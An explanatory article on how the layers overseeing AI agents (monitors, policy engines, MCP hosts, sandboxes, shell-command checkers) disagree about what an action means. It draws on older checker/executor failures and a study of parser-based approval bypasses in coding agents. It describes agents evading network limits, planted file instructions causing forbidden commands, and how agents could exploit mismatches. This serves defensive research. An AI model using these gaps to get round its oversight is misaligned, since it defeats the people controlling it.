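# Semantic mismatch between the layers that oversee an AI agent

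## The layers that check an agent's actions, and how they come to disagree

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step of a task and acts through tools, which are functions that read a file, send a message, run a command or change a database. The model can misread its instructions or follow instructions that a stranger planted in a web page, so developers add checks between the model's proposed actions and their execution. A *layer* here means any component that interprets an agent's action and can permit, stop, record or execute it. The agent itself is a layer because it interprets its own instructions. Other layers include a second AI model that reviews the agent's actions, a program that applies written rules to them, and the underlying operating system.

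Even when all of these layers work as designed, control can fail because they attach different meanings to the same words and commands, a problem called *semantic mismatch*. If one layer treats a command as destructive when it contains the word "delete", and another only if it permanently erases data, some commands will count as destructive in one layer and harmless in the other. The problem is older than AI agents. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (Kim, Choi and Lee, 2026) cites software that inspects a virtual machine from outside as the classic case. This software reads raw machine state but has to enforce rules about things like files and processes.

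The Model Context Protocol (MCP) defines the format of the messages between AI agents and tools. The AI company Anthropic released it as open source in November 2024, and *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure* (McCaffrey, 2026) calls it the standard method of connecting agents to tools. MCP connects a *host*, the application that runs the model and interacts with the user, to *servers*, programs that each offer some tools, such as searching a mailbox or saving a file. When the model calls a tool, the host sends the tool's name and arguments to the server, which does the work and returns a result.

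### One call, from instruction to effect

Suppose an employee asks an agent to write up the September figures and save the report in the shared reports folder. The agent looks up the figures, writes the text and proposes a call to a tool named `save_file`, with a path and the text as arguments. A colleague's September report is already saved at that path, and there is no other copy.

The agent has the conversation, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls, which is more context than most of the later layers have. It does not have the folder's contents, because it did not request a listing. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the checks in the company's coding agent, lists this sort of error among the causes of dangerous actions. An agent may mistake a shared resource for a test resource, or someone else's branch of the code for its own.

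Next comes the *monitor*, a component, often a second AI model, that judges the agent's actions as the agent proposes them or after they happen. Anthropic's monitor receives the user's messages and the bare tool calls. The developers strip out the agent's own prose, so that the agent cannot argue the monitor into a wrong decision, and they strip out tool results, because planted instructions usually arrive that way. The price is that the monitor cannot tell whether an identifier in a call came from a real lookup or from the model's invention. In the case of the report it receives a request to put a document in a folder and a call that puts a document in that folder, and it has no ground for objecting. (Had the folder been inside the project the agent was working on, the call would not have reached this monitor at all. In the design Anthropic described, Claude Code lets such writes through,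 on the ground that version control makes them easy to review.)

The host has to decide whether to ask the employee for confirmation. According to Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation and enforces consent. To decide, it can use the labels that the server's author attached to each tool, including one for whether the tool is destructive. This author thought of saving as adding something and marked `save_file` as not destructive, so the host does not ask.

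An organisation may also place a *policy engine* in front of the server. This is software that applies written rules to a request and returns allow, ask or deny. AWS's *Policy Overview*, the documentation of one such engine, gives the example of a 450-dollar refund. A gateway turns the tool call into a request with four parts: the principal (the user's identity, from a login token), the action (the tool's name), the resource (the gateway itself) and the context (the order number and the amount). A rule that permits refunds below 500 dollars for this user then allows the request. According to a companion page, AWS's *Schema constraints*, the context contains only the arguments of the call, except when guardrails are used. Rules therefore cannot refer to what the employee typed or what a file contained before. For the report, the engine receives an identity, the name `save_file`, a path and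 some text. A rule that forbids calls containing a deletion verb would not match this request.

Better rules would not remove this limit on what such an engine can decide. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes an agent's permission to call an interface from the authority to make a particular call for this task and this user. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, give the example of a permission to read email, which lets an agent summarise meeting notes but also extract password-reset links.

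The server receives the tool's name and arguments, and by the protocol's design it should not be able to read the whole conversation. When it opens the path for writing, the operating system confirms that the server's account may write in that folder, and the server overwrites the colleague's report.

Real deployments vary in the number and order of these layers, and a check's position affects what information it receives. In the system that Shaw (2026) built and tested in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, a wrapper inside the agent's own process receives every argument of a call but no network destination, while a proxy on the network path receives the destination but only the top-level fields of the message. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, point out that checks on tool calls miss what a tool does once it is running, such as a commit inside a script that the agent wrote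 earlier. Operating-system sandboxes can control a running tool's access to resources, they note, but do not track which action the access belongs to. As *Kairos* (2026) defines it, an event at the operating-system boundary does not record the action that started it.

How much this missing context matters depends on the rules people want to enforce. Zheng and colleagues collected the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and found 1,127 rules that software could in principle check by observing the agent's work. Only 26.4% were complete as written. The rest referred to something in the project ("the full test suite") or in the current task ("without approval"), so a layer that has the rule but not that context cannot apply it. AI models did most of the labelling, and people reviewed a sample of 100 statements. All the projects are code repositories, so the share may well differ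 for agents that handle mail or invoices.

### False allows and false blocks

Here, an *action* means a call together with the state of the world in which it runs. Saving to an empty path and saving over the only copy of a report are therefore different actions, even though the text of the call is identical. The *effect* of an action is what it changes in the world, as distinct from its name, text or label. One call can have several effects. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) gives the example of fetching a web address, which may produce a sequence of events for a monitor to judge.

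Each layer i has a set Dᵢ of actions that it classifies as destructive. Layers i and j have a semantic mismatch about an action if the action is in only one of Dᵢ and Dⱼ. The same definition works for "allowed", "user" or any other term that a layer uses to make decisions.

Determining which layer is wrong in a mismatch requires another set, F, which contains the actions whose effects the intended policy forbids. The intended policy is that of the *principal*, the person or organisation on whose authority the agent acts. Assume that every layer stops the actions it counts as destructive and no others. An action in F but outside Dᵢ is then a *false allow* by layer i, and an action in Dᵢ but outside F is a *false block*. Every mismatch therefore contains an error. If the disputed action is in F, the layer that passes it commits a false allow; otherwise, the layer that stops it commits a false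 block. An error does not always produce a mismatch, because all the layers can make the same error.

When any layer in a chain can stop an action, the chain stops every action that at least one layer would stop. An extra layer can therefore only remove false allows and add false blocks. This is the usual argument for having several checks, and it holds if every layer checks the action. In Claude Code, however, a rule that the user wrote earlier can approve a command before the monitor receives it. Sometimes a layer also cannot complete its check. A system *fails closed* if it then refuses the action and *fails open* if it proceeds. By default, Shaw's system proceeded and raised an alert.

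A second limit applies whatever a layer's definition of "destructive". If two actions produce the same input for a layer, and the layer always gives the same answer to the same input, it must stop both or pass both. If only one of the actions is in F, the layer will be wrong about one of them. The two ways of saving a file are such a pair for any layer that receives only the text of the call.

### Five calls under three definitions

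The table applies three plausible definitions of "destructive" to five calls, assuming all the facts about each call are known. The program that made the temporary file can recreate it, a script can refill the test table, and an administrator can re-enter the access rule.

| Call | Loses data that cannot be recreated | Contains a deletion verb | Carries a destructive label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a temporary file (`delete_file`) | no | yes | yes |
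| Overwrite a report (`save_file`) | yes | no | no |
| Send an email (`send_email`) | no | no | no |
| Drop a test table (`run_sql`) | no | yes | yes |
| Remove an access rule (`update_access`) | no | no | yes |

The last column depends on how the people who write servers label their tools. In a post on these labels, the Model Context Protocol maintainers (2026) explain "destructive" as the opposite of "additive", which is why removing an access rule gets a yes. By that standard, a tool that can replace a file is also destructive, so `save_file` is mislabelled. If it had no labels, the protocol's defaults would have marked it as potentially destructive, and a host that follows the defaults would have asked for confirmation. The label also applies to the whole tool rather than to each call, so `run_sql` carries it even for a query that only reads. The maintainers treat all such labels as hints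 that a host should not trust unless it trusts the server, and they leave enforcement to network controls and sandboxes.

The three definitions agree only about the email. If the principal intends to prevent data loss, the verb rule and the label both falsely block the calls on the temporary file and the test table, and the label also falsely blocks the call on the access rule. Both allow the call that overwrites the report, which is the only one of the five that loses data.

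A monitor with the first definition ought to catch it. But the monitor in the example received only a path and some text, which did not show that a report already existed there. The harmful call therefore passes every layer. The policy engine and the host allow it because their definitions leave it out, and the monitor allows it because it lacks the information needed to apply its definition correctly. Rewording the monitor's instructions would not help, but giving it more input would. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code's monitor now receives the current state of the code repository before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and it checks whether the destination of a push is public or private.

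The first definition still isn't necessarily correct, because removing an access rule can open a payroll database to the whole company without losing any data.

### Failures that are not mismatches

A false allow can also happen when no layer checks the action. Security engineers use the term complete mediation for the opposite property, that every request has to pass the check. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an incident during internal training and evaluation at OpenAI, with some safeguards switched off. The agents got around network restrictions by having a shared package service send requests for them, and went on to compromise systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Those requests bypassed the limit on direct connections, so the failure was not a misinterpretation. Similarly, the enforcement system in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026)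 covers only actions that pass through the points where its developers inserted checks.

Kim and colleagues make the same distinction in their collection of security incidents from 2014 to 2025. They dropped six of 81 candidates because the first check was absent or broken. In the remaining 75, a correctly built check let something through, and the receiving system then relied on a property the check had never established. The candidates came from catalogues and reports of real attacks, so the 75 cases show that the pattern recurs across operating systems, cloud services and software supply chains, but they provide little evidence about what share of all breaches it causes.

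The commit hidden inside a script is a borderline case between a mismatch and a missing check. It counts as a mismatch because a layer examined the call that ran the script and, by its own interpretation, classified the call as harmless. If the script had run by a route that no layer examined, it would have been a missing check.

The layers can also agree and still miss a harmful action, because the policy itself is inadequate. Suppose the email in the table carries a customer list to an outsider, and the only written rule is to stop destructive actions. The email destroys nothing under any of the three definitions, so every layer allows it. Shaw uses the term "common-mode fault" for a related case in software, where two policy engines share defective code. The defect changes both engines in the same way, so comparing them does not reveal it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the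 general point that enforcing a policy does not establish that the policy captures what people intended.

An agent may also disobey knowingly, classifying an action as the other layers do and taking it anyway. Anthropic separates honest mistakes about what an action touches from three other causes: an agent that understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve, an agent hijacked by planted instructions, and a model with a goal of its own. Only the honest mistake is clearly a mismatch. The monitor's defence is to block the action in all four cases, but the repair depends on the cause, because a clearer shared definition helps only an agent that misunderstood. An agent looking for a way round its checks can also exploit any mismatch it finds.

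### Where mismatches come from

Some disagreements arise because two layers read the same input differently. The July release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP, 2026) began requiring requests sent over the web to repeat the tool's name in the header, so that a gateway can authorise the call without opening the body. A gateway could then approve the tool named in the header while the server ran a different one named in the body, so MCP also requires any server that processes the body to reject a request in which the two names differ. Shell commands generally have no equivalent safeguard. *ParseGap* (2026) compared what coding agents authorise with what shells execute, and obtained policy-violating effects in all 16 of its pairings of agent and model.

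In other cases, both layers read a field correctly but take it to stand for different things. The "resource" in AWS's authorization request is the gateway. An administrator who expects it to be the file or database that the call will change could write a rule about the resource that covers neither.

The third source of disagreement, shown in the table, is that the layers use the same word but define it differently. It is the hardest of the three to settle by engineering alone. A standard can require two copies of a name to match, and documentation can define a field, but whether dropping a test database table is destructive depends on what someone was keeping in it.

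## Security failures in which a checker and an executor read the same input differently

Security engineers have been repairing such mismatches for decades and have learned where the repairs stop working. The *checker* is the layer that decides whether an input is acceptable, and the *executor* is the layer that acts on it. The three cases here concern network traffic, requests to an operating system and the privileges of phone apps. Similar mismatches occur between web servers, between programs that check certificates, and between coding agents and the shells that run their commands.

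### Packets that a monitor and a computer put together differently

Data crosses the internet in packets. A packet too large for part of the route can travel as fragments, which the receiving computer puts back together. A longer exchange, such as a request to a web server, may need many packets. These can arrive out of order, so the receiver sorts them by sequence number.

A network intrusion detection system monitors network traffic for attacks. In the late 1990s, most commercial products copied passing packets and searched them for strings known from earlier attacks. Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, argued that this design could not work reliably because the packets do not contain enough information to determine what happens on the receiving computers. They added that such a monitor always fails open, since traffic keeps flowing if the monitor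 crashes.

The monitor reads every packet that passes its point on the network and reassembles them by its own rules. The receiving computer reads only the packets that reach it and that it accepts, and follows its operating system's rules. If the monitor accepts a packet that the receiver discards, the monitor's version of the text has extra characters, which can break up a telltale word and cause a search for it to fail. Ptacek and Newsham called this insertion. In the opposite case, evasion, the receiver accepts a packet that the monitor discards, so the monitor's version has gaps. Making the monitor stricter doesn't solve the problem, because it then discards more packets, which reduces insertion but increases evasion.

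Both readings can be reasonable. Sometimes two fragments contain different data for the same stretch of a packet, and the receiver has to choose between them. Ptacek and Newsham found that Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.6 always kept the data that arrived first, while Linux and several versions of Unix preferred the newer data in one of the two ways that fragments can overlap, as the standard suggested. On a network with both kinds of computer, any single rule in the monitor was therefore wrong for some of the machines. To apply the right rule to each machine, the monitor needed a record of which operating system was running at each address. Some of the information a monitor needs is hard to supply even in principle. For example, a computer that has run out of memory discards packets that it would normally accept, and the monitor has no easy way of detecting this.

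Ptacek and Newsham tested four of the most popular products, and all four were vulnerable to every class of attack they tried. This result supports their argument less than it seems to, because some of the failures came from unfinished software. According to Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, none of the four reassembled fragments correctly, although the protocol requires every receiver to do so. A diligent developer could fix that. Overlapping fragments are a harder problem, because a developer who can change only the monitor cannot determine which version the receiver will keep.

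Handley and colleagues therefore proposed changing the traffic. Their *normaliser*, a device in the path of everything entering a site, rewrites ambiguous packets so that only one reading is left. If a sender transmits the same stretch of data twice with different contents, the normaliser can replace the second version with the first. The monitor then needs no information about how the receiver handles such conflicts. The three researchers went through the protocols systematically and found more than 70 such normalisations. They reported that their program processed 100,000 packets a second in a test that copied packets within memory, and inferred that a version inside the operating system could keep up with a link of 100 megabits a second in both directions.

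The normaliser has drawbacks that a passive monitor does not. It alters traffic that the two ends may have wanted unchanged, and some normalisations weaken guarantees that the protocols are supposed to provide. It must also track open connections, so an attacker can try to fill its memory or force a restart that makes it lose track of them. Handley and colleagues also describe one ambiguity in TCP, the protocol that carries most web traffic, that normalisation cannot resolve.

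They argued against relying on the simpler method of treating ambiguous packets as a sign of attack, because ordinary networks carry a noticeable amount of strange but harmless traffic, including inconsistent copies of the same data. Alarms triggered by all such traffic would often be false, and a true alarm would show only that somebody might be attacking, without identifying the attack.

### A monitor with its own copy of the operating system's records

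A program must request access from the operating system to open a file or accept a network connection, and each such request is a *system call*. Janus confines an untrusted program by intercepting these calls. A module in the kernel, the core of the operating system, pauses the program while a separate process checks the call against a written policy and allows or denies it. Unlike the network monitor, Janus runs on the same machine as the executor and can refuse a call, but *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes how it still failed.

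Suppose the policy lets a web server accept connections over TCP but not over UDP, a simpler protocol that the server still needs for looking up the addresses of other computers. When the server creates a socket, which is an endpoint for network traffic, the kernel gives it a number. The later call to start accepting traffic identifies the socket only by this number. Janus looked up the number in its own records, where it had stored each socket's protocol at creation, while the kernel used a separate table. Janus's developers had overlooked some of the calls that Unix programs can use to reassign these numbers. After such a call, Janus could still have TCP on record for a number that now belonged to a UDP socket, and let the server accept UDP traffic that the policy forbade.

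Keeping a record was sensible because it needed no change to the operating system and saved the time of querying the kernel at every decision. Experienced Unix programmers wrote this part and others reviewed the code, but nobody noticed the error until a rewrite several years later. This suggests that careful review is not a reliable way to keep two copies of the same state in agreement.

The developers made Janus query the kernel for the socket's type when making a decision, rather than adding the overlooked calls to its record-keeping. This also protects against any such calls they had still not thought of. They fixed the handling of file names in the same way. Janus at first worked out for itself which file a path referred to, but the answer depends on the process using the path, since two processes can have different root directories. In the later version, the kernel's own function resolves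 the path on behalf of the monitored program, which shortened the policy engine by several hundred lines. Garfinkel's general advice is to reuse the operating system's functions and query it for its state whenever possible. Anthropic followed the same principle when it gave Claude Code's monitor the current state of the repository.

The result of a check can be correct at first but out of date by the time the action runs. If two processes share the memory that holds a file name, one can change the name after Janus has read it and before the kernel does. The developers closed this gap by first copying such arguments into kernel memory, so that the checker and the executor read the same copy. About a quarter of the kernel module's code was for this purpose.

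They could not do the same with the file system, because other programs may rename files and directories at any moment. Garfinkel describes three successive rules for handling symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. Each rule looked sufficient but turned out to have a flaw. Janus did not support multi-threaded programs at all, because their threads share so much state. Watson, in *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers*, later demonstrated attacks that exploited timing in three other systems of this type.

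Garfinkel also found that refusing a call can do harm. Many programs start with full privileges and then make a system call to give them up. If the monitor denies that call and the program doesn't check whether it succeeded, the program keeps running with the privileges it tried to drop. Several common services on FreeBSD, a Unix system, did not check. This qualifies the usual argument for adding layers, because wrongly blocking a call can leave a program in a more dangerous state than having no monitor would. Garfinkel advised either letting such calls through or aborting the whole program.

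### Several parsers for one list of privileges

Apple's operating systems control what an app may do partly through *entitlements*, named privileges stored in the app's signature. There are more than a thousand. Apple makes the final signature on App Store apps, so it controls which entitlements they have. Developers who install apps on their own devices sign the apps themselves, and Apple signs only an accompanying profile that lists the few entitlements such an app may have. The system must then check that the app's signature contains only entitlements the profile allows.

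The list used to be in XML, a text format built from nested tags, and a program needs a *parser* to turn the text into usable data. In *Psychic Paper*, Siguza (2020) counted at least four parsers that read entitlements in iOS, the iPhone's operating system. The process that compared the app's list with the profile used one of them. The kernel and various system services used others to decide whether a running app held a particular privilege. If the list was malformed in the right way, the checking parser found no forbidden entitlements, while the other parsers found several and the system granted them. This let an ordinary app escape the sandbox that confines it.

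According to Siguza, the parsers agreed on valid lists and disagreed only about which text to skip in slightly invalid ones. Siguza wrote that the flaw lay in the design of the whole system rather than in any particular piece of code. This seems right about the differences between the parsers, since a malformed file has no correct reading for one of them to miss. But accepting malformed files at all in a security decision is harder to defend. Still, writing a parser that handles XML exactly as specified is notoriously difficult. Fratric (2023), of Google's security team Project Zero, challenged an audience to find two XML parsers that give the same output for every input.

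Siguza had known about the flaw for more than three years when Apple repaired it in May 2020. The repair was, of all things, another parser. The system compares the new parser's result with the results of two of the older ones, and if they differ, it kills the app. Nobody has to decide which parser is right. MCP's rule about tool names in headers and bodies works in the same way. The weakness of this kind of repair is that it detects only disagreements among the readings that it compares. (An advisory for the same release, reproduced in Rapid7's *CVE-2020-9842* (2020), describes a fault in entitlement parsing that also affected Macs, watches and Apple's television boxes. It is probably the same flaw.)

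Apple later changed the entitlement format to DER (Distinguished Encoding Rules), a binary format that digital certificates also use. According to Apple's *Using the latest code signature format*, iOS 15 and later check for entitlements in DER and will not launch apps with the older kind of signature. Each DER item consists of a type, a length and the content, and the rules are meant to allow only one way of writing any given content. Apple also wrote a single new library to read DER, with apparently identical versions inside and outside the kernel.

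This library had only one parser, but it contained at least three separate pieces of code for stepping through the list of entitlements. Fratric examined it and told colleagues that it had no vulnerabilities, since a single parser seemed to leave no room for conflicting readings. The code that compared the list with the profile used each entry's stated length to find the next entry, as the format intends. The code that handled the kernel's later queries about particular privileges ignored the length and continued from wherever the entry's value ended. The two methods give the same result for an ordinary list, but a crafted list could include an entitlement that the comparison missed and the kernel's query still found.

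In this case the checker followed the rules, so improving how it read the input would not have helped. Fratric's flaw was less serious in practice than Siguza's because most services outside the kernel still looked up entitlements in the older way, which agreed with the check. On a Mac, Fratric used kernel functions that should have been off limits even to an administrator's program, but did not build a complete attack. The flaw had already disappeared from the newest versions of the systems, apparently because somebody had reorganised the code for other reasons. Apple's December 2022 patch made sure that an entry contains only a name and a value.

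A format with only one correct encoding limits what a well-behaved program will write, but code that reads the file may still break the rules, even if all of that code is in one library. The mismatch could not have occurred if the system had read the list once, checked the result and used that result for every later decision. Janus did this for file names by moving them into kernel memory before checking them.

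### What a passed check establishes

The 2026 study of trust-boundary semantic gaps by Kim and colleagues gives a general condition for failures of this kind. Let A be anything that passes from one system to another, such as a message, a login token or a software update. Write Φ(A) for the assertions that a correctly working check establishes when A passes it, and R(A) for the security requirements that the receiving system places on A. There is a gap when

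Φ(A) ⊭ R(A),

which means that the assertions do not entail the requirements: all of the assertions can be true while a requirement is false. In Siguza's case, the check established that the list of entitlements was within the profile *as the checking parser read it*. The kernel needed the list to be within the profile *as the kernel's parser read it*. The second statement follows from the first only if the two parsers agree.

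Kim and colleagues applied the condition to their 75 incidents from 2014 to 2025 and sorted the missing assurances into four dimensions. An incident can belong to several dimensions.

| Dimension | What the passed check leaves open | Incidents (of 75) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Whether the actor behind the input is the one the receiver means to trust | 64 | 85.3% |
| Spatial | Whether the input and its effects stay within the intended destination and scope | 62 | 82.7% |
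| Interpretation | Whether the input causes only the behaviour the receiver intends | 59 | 78.7% |
| Temporal | Whether what the check established is still true when the receiver relies on it | 40 | 53.3% |

A stolen but valid password is an Identity gap. The timing faults in Janus would count as Temporal. Log4Shell, a 2021 flaw in a widely used logging program, belongs under both Interpretation and Spatial because the program treated part of a logged text as an instruction, which made it contact a server the attacker controlled.

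The researchers kept only incidents with such a gap, so the shares are not base rates. The 78.7% is how often a certain label occurs among known failures of this type. It doesn't measure how often an input that passes a check goes on to do harm, because the collection leaves out all the inputs that passed and did none. The evidence comes from public reports, and the researchers assigned a label only where a report supported it, so they may have missed gaps that the reports described poorly. The labels also overlap a great deal, with 225 in total, an average of three per incident, and only five incidents that have just one. The ranking of the dimensions therefore gives little help in deciding which kind of gap to repair first.

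The 59 Interpretation incidents don't include cases like Apple's either. The study assumes that the check works correctly, so it excludes parser bugs, but it counts disagreements between parsers as Interpretation. The two Apple flaws show how fine this distinction is. Siguza's fits the study's definition because the parsers disagreed about files that have no correct reading. Fratric's doesn't, because it was a bug in which one piece of code ignored a length that it should have used. Yet both flaws gave an app privileges that the check had not approved. Kim and colleagues don't seem to have applied the distinction entirely consistently themselves. They list memory-safety violations among the reasons for excluding candidates, but mention memory corruption when describing incidents that they kept.

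The condition is more useful for deciding where to put a repair, as their analysis of the SolarWinds attack illustrates. In 2020 about 18,000 organisations installed an update to SolarWinds' network-management software that contained a backdoor. The attackers had got into the company's build system and replaced source files just before compilation. SolarWinds then signed the resulting program, and customers verified the signature. The signature was valid, but it established only that the program was the one SolarWinds had signed, so even stricter signature checks could not have exposed the backdoor. Rebuilding the program independently from the intended source and comparing the results would have shown a difference, because that tests whether the program matches its intended source, which is what customers were relying on.

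## Coding agents: the command that is approved and the command that runs

A coding agent searches, edits and tests a project largely by writing shell commands. A *shell*, such as Bash, reads a line of text and runs the programs it specifies. It splits the line into separate commands, removes quotation marks, fills in variables, expands patterns into lists of file names and sends output to files. Few users would approve every line by hand, so agents run some commands without asking. Many agents use a checker that parses the text to decide which commands to approve. The agent then passes the original text of an approved command to a shell, which parses it again, much like the arrangement that failed with Apple's entitlements.

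### Two readings of one line

Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for the command line, has one of the more cautious checkers. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, each rule a user writes pairs the opening words of a command with a decision to allow it, ask first or forbid it. If a line consists only of plain words joined by the simplest operators, Codex splits it into individual commands, compares each one with the rules and applies the strictest decision. It treats a line that contains variables, redirections or wildcards as a single item, which a rule for a harmless command normally won't match.

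Other checkers accept more of the shell's language, so they have more to get right. GitHub's draft *Bash Command Parser Specification* describes the parser that serves Copilot's permission handler as a "lightweight recognizer" of command names. A lightweight design is reasonable for a program that only has to find names, but Bash's grammar is complicated. For example, a semicolon ends a command unless it is inside quotation marks, and the rules for quotation marks have exceptions too. A checker that gets an exception wrong may read a line as one harmless command with a long argument when Bash would run it as two commands.

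Such errors are common. *ParseGap* counts 171 published security advisories about bypassed shell approvals between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, accounts for 113 of them, and ten well-known products account for the other 58. These counts are a poor guide to which product is worst, because they also depend on how hard people have looked. The security company Adversa AI found bypasses of this kind in 10 of 11 open-source agents, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

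### How ParseGap defines a violation

*ParseGap* tested eight agents in November 2026: Roo Code, Cline, Continue, OpenCode, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Mistral Vibe and Codex CLI. The researchers gave each test command to the vendor's unmodified checker. Separately, they ran the command in Bash, inside an isolated container with no network and a freshly reset project. They recorded which programs started and which files changed, both in the project and in selected places outside it. They used these recorded effects as the standard of comparison so that they didn't have to trust a third parser to interpret the command.

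Let s be the text of a command and σ the state in which it runs, including the files and environment variables. Eff(s, σ) is the set of effects that the researchers observe when Bash runs s in σ without a sandbox. A policy Π prohibits some effects, and a checker G returns δ(s), which is allow, ask or deny. A command is *active* if Eff(s, σ) contains at least one effect that Π prohibits. The checker commits a violation when

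s is active and δ(s) = allow.

This is a false allow, judged by what the command does. A malformed command that does nothing is not active, so blocking or allowing it doesn't affect a checker's results. The main policy permits about two dozen commands for inspecting files and repositories, plus restricted uses of two more programs. It prohibits every lasting change to a file and every program not on the list. Reading a private file is not a violation, so the results don't cover leaks.

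The researchers wrote the policy themselves and expressed it in each product's settings as faithfully as the settings allowed, but a rule that names a program often cannot also forbid that program from writing. A vendor could fairly object that its checker did what its documentation promises. *ParseGap* accepts this for its main example, in which the checker, the shell and the utility all follow their own specifications. The violation count therefore measures how far a product falls short of what a user probably wanted, not how many bugs it has.

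The researchers traced the violations to 17 root causes. Two were permissive default settings, and the other 15 were defects. Seven of the defects were differences in parsing, one was a fault in the order of rules, five were gaps involving utilities, environment variables or redirections, and two were faults in sandboxing or in classifying dangerous commands.

### Parsing and the behaviour of utilities

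ParseGap locates violations at three boundaries. The first is parsing, where the checker allows a command because it identifies the command's start, end, or words differently from Bash. One such fault was in tree-sitter-bash, an open-source parser that several agents use. In Mistral Vibe and Gemini CLI, the fault hid a second command inside the arguments of a permitted one. Even an explicit rule against the second command had no effect, because the agents never checked that command against their rules.

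At the second boundary, the checker and the shell interpret every word of the command the same way, but the program it names, which *ParseGap* calls a utility, causes the prohibited effect. Programs that search, sort or compare text can often also save their output to a file, and some can start another program. A user who allows one by name is usually thinking of its ordinary job. *ParseGap* collects 55 active cases of this kind from the utilities' manuals, and every checker allowed some of them.

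| Agent | Allowed, of 405 active commands testing shell syntax | Allowed, of 55 active commands using permitted utilities | Harmless read-only commands stopped, of 161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Code | 54.6% | 47 | 1.9% |
| Cline | 44.0% | 44 | not comparable |
| Roo Code | 55.8% | 41 | 2.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 4.0% | 41 | 3.7% |
| OpenCode | 3.7% | 41 | 2.5% |
| Codex CLI | 3.0% | 39 | 23.0% |
| Mistral Vibe | 1.5% | 20 | 17.4% |
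| Continue | 3.7% | 9 | 11.2% |

The syntax column includes failures other than parsing errors. In Qwen Code, one check correctly noticed a nested command and required the agent to ask, but a user's allow rule could override that requirement. Still, the first two columns differ greatly. Codex refused to interpret complicated lines, which kept its rate on syntax to 3%, but it allowed 39 of the 55 utility cases. Those can consist entirely of plain words, so a perfect parser would have done no better on them.

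Mistral Vibe had special guards for 15 programs and still allowed 20 cases. A list of dangerous options has to be complete to be safe, and a complete list is hard to write because programs have accumulated features over decades. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a mode in which Codex automatically runs only read operations known to be safe and asks before running Git commands with options that write output or override the configuration. A user's own rule for the opening words of a command doesn't include such checks.

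### When approval removes the sandbox

A sandbox limits what a running program can do, regardless of how the checker classified its name, so it should catch the utility cases. But in failures at ParseGap's third boundary, confinement, the agent runs the command under looser limits than those of the sandbox the user selected, which allows a prohibited effect that the selected sandbox would have prevented.

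Codex's read-only sandbox worked well by itself, and none of the 55 utility commands made a lasting change to a file. But when every part of a command matched an allow rule, Codex ran the command without the sandbox, even if the user had selected read-only mode. The checker approved 39 of the 55 commands, so those would run without the sandbox they needed. Ten live runs confirmed that the sandbox was missing, but the full count of 39 is partly inferred from the approvals. In one kind of run, a permitted text editor started a program that the rules explicitly forbade.

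This follows from OpenAI's definition of "allow" in the Codex rules, which is to run the command outside the sandbox without prompting, though *ParseGap* lists it as a defect. The definition is sensible because Codex can run many commands inside the sandbox without asking, so approval matters mostly when a command has to leave it, for example to reach the network. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, accordingly place approval at the sandbox boundary. OpenAI (2026) also lets common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval when its own engineers use Codex.

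A user could easily understand the settings differently. *Inside the Codex sandbox* (Bolin, 2026) describes the sandbox as a set of limits that the user controls. Someone who selects read-only mode and then allows a text-inspection program probably means that the program may run within those limits. In Codex, the same rule lets the program run without them. The documentation is clear enough on this point, but the user has to read the definition of an ordinary word, "allow", to find out.

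The usual argument for several layers assumes that each layer works independently. In Codex, the checker's answer determined whether a command ran in the sandbox, so one mistake was enough to defeat both. Approval and containment are better kept independent. An allow rule should let a command run without asking the user but keep the sandbox's limits in place, and a command that needs to leave the sandbox should require a separate permission that specifies the wider access.

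Claude Code links approval and sandboxing differently. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, sandboxed commands still go through the normal permission process unless the user chooses a mode that can run them without asking. That mode can skip the approval prompt because the command is sandboxed, which is safer than skipping the sandbox because the user has approved the command. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start, so Claude's file tools and MCP servers run outside it.

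### Whether a complete agent runs the command

A checker's approval doesn't establish that the complete agent will run the command, so *ParseGap* also tested the complete agents with two models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Under rules meant to restrict the agents, the prohibited effect occurred in 32 of 33 trials with the first model and 24 of 33 with the second. A check stopped the command as given in only two of the other ten trials, both with Qwen Code. In six, the model never called the shell, and in the remaining two it wrapped the command in another one, which made the agent ask for approval.

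Fourteen of the sixteen successful pairings of agent and model came from these restricted trials. The other two, both with Continue, used a default that allows shell commands when nobody is present to answer, so they are weak evidence of a mismatch.

The researchers told the models directly to run the commands, so the results show that the effects are possible, but not how often they would occur in normal work. In a smaller test, the instructions came from a file in the project, as they might in a real attack on OpenCode or Roo Code. All nine attempts succeeded with GPT-5.6 Luna, and three of nine succeeded with DeepSeek's model. The difference between the models is only somewhat encouraging, because a vendor can't rely on the model to refuse commands that a faulty check lets through.

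### Running the plan that passed the check

The same researchers built ShellPlan so that the command text is interpreted only once. It compiles the text into a *plan*, a data structure that lists each program, its arguments and its input and output files. It checks this plan against the policy and then executes the same plan. It starts each program with an operating system call that takes the program and its arguments as separate items. No shell receives the text, so none can split it differently. A command that ShellPlan can't compile or approve goes to a person.

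Janus's developers applied this principle, executing exactly what was checked, when they copied file names into kernel memory. It addresses parsing but not utilities. An early version of ShellPlan with a single reading and no knowledge of utilities still allowed 32 of the 55 utility cases. The finished version therefore specifies which options each common inspection program may receive and how many file names. Anything the specification doesn't mention goes to a person. Mistral Vibe instead lists dangerous options, so an omission from its list causes a false allow, whereas an omission from ShellPlan's list of permitted options causes a false block.

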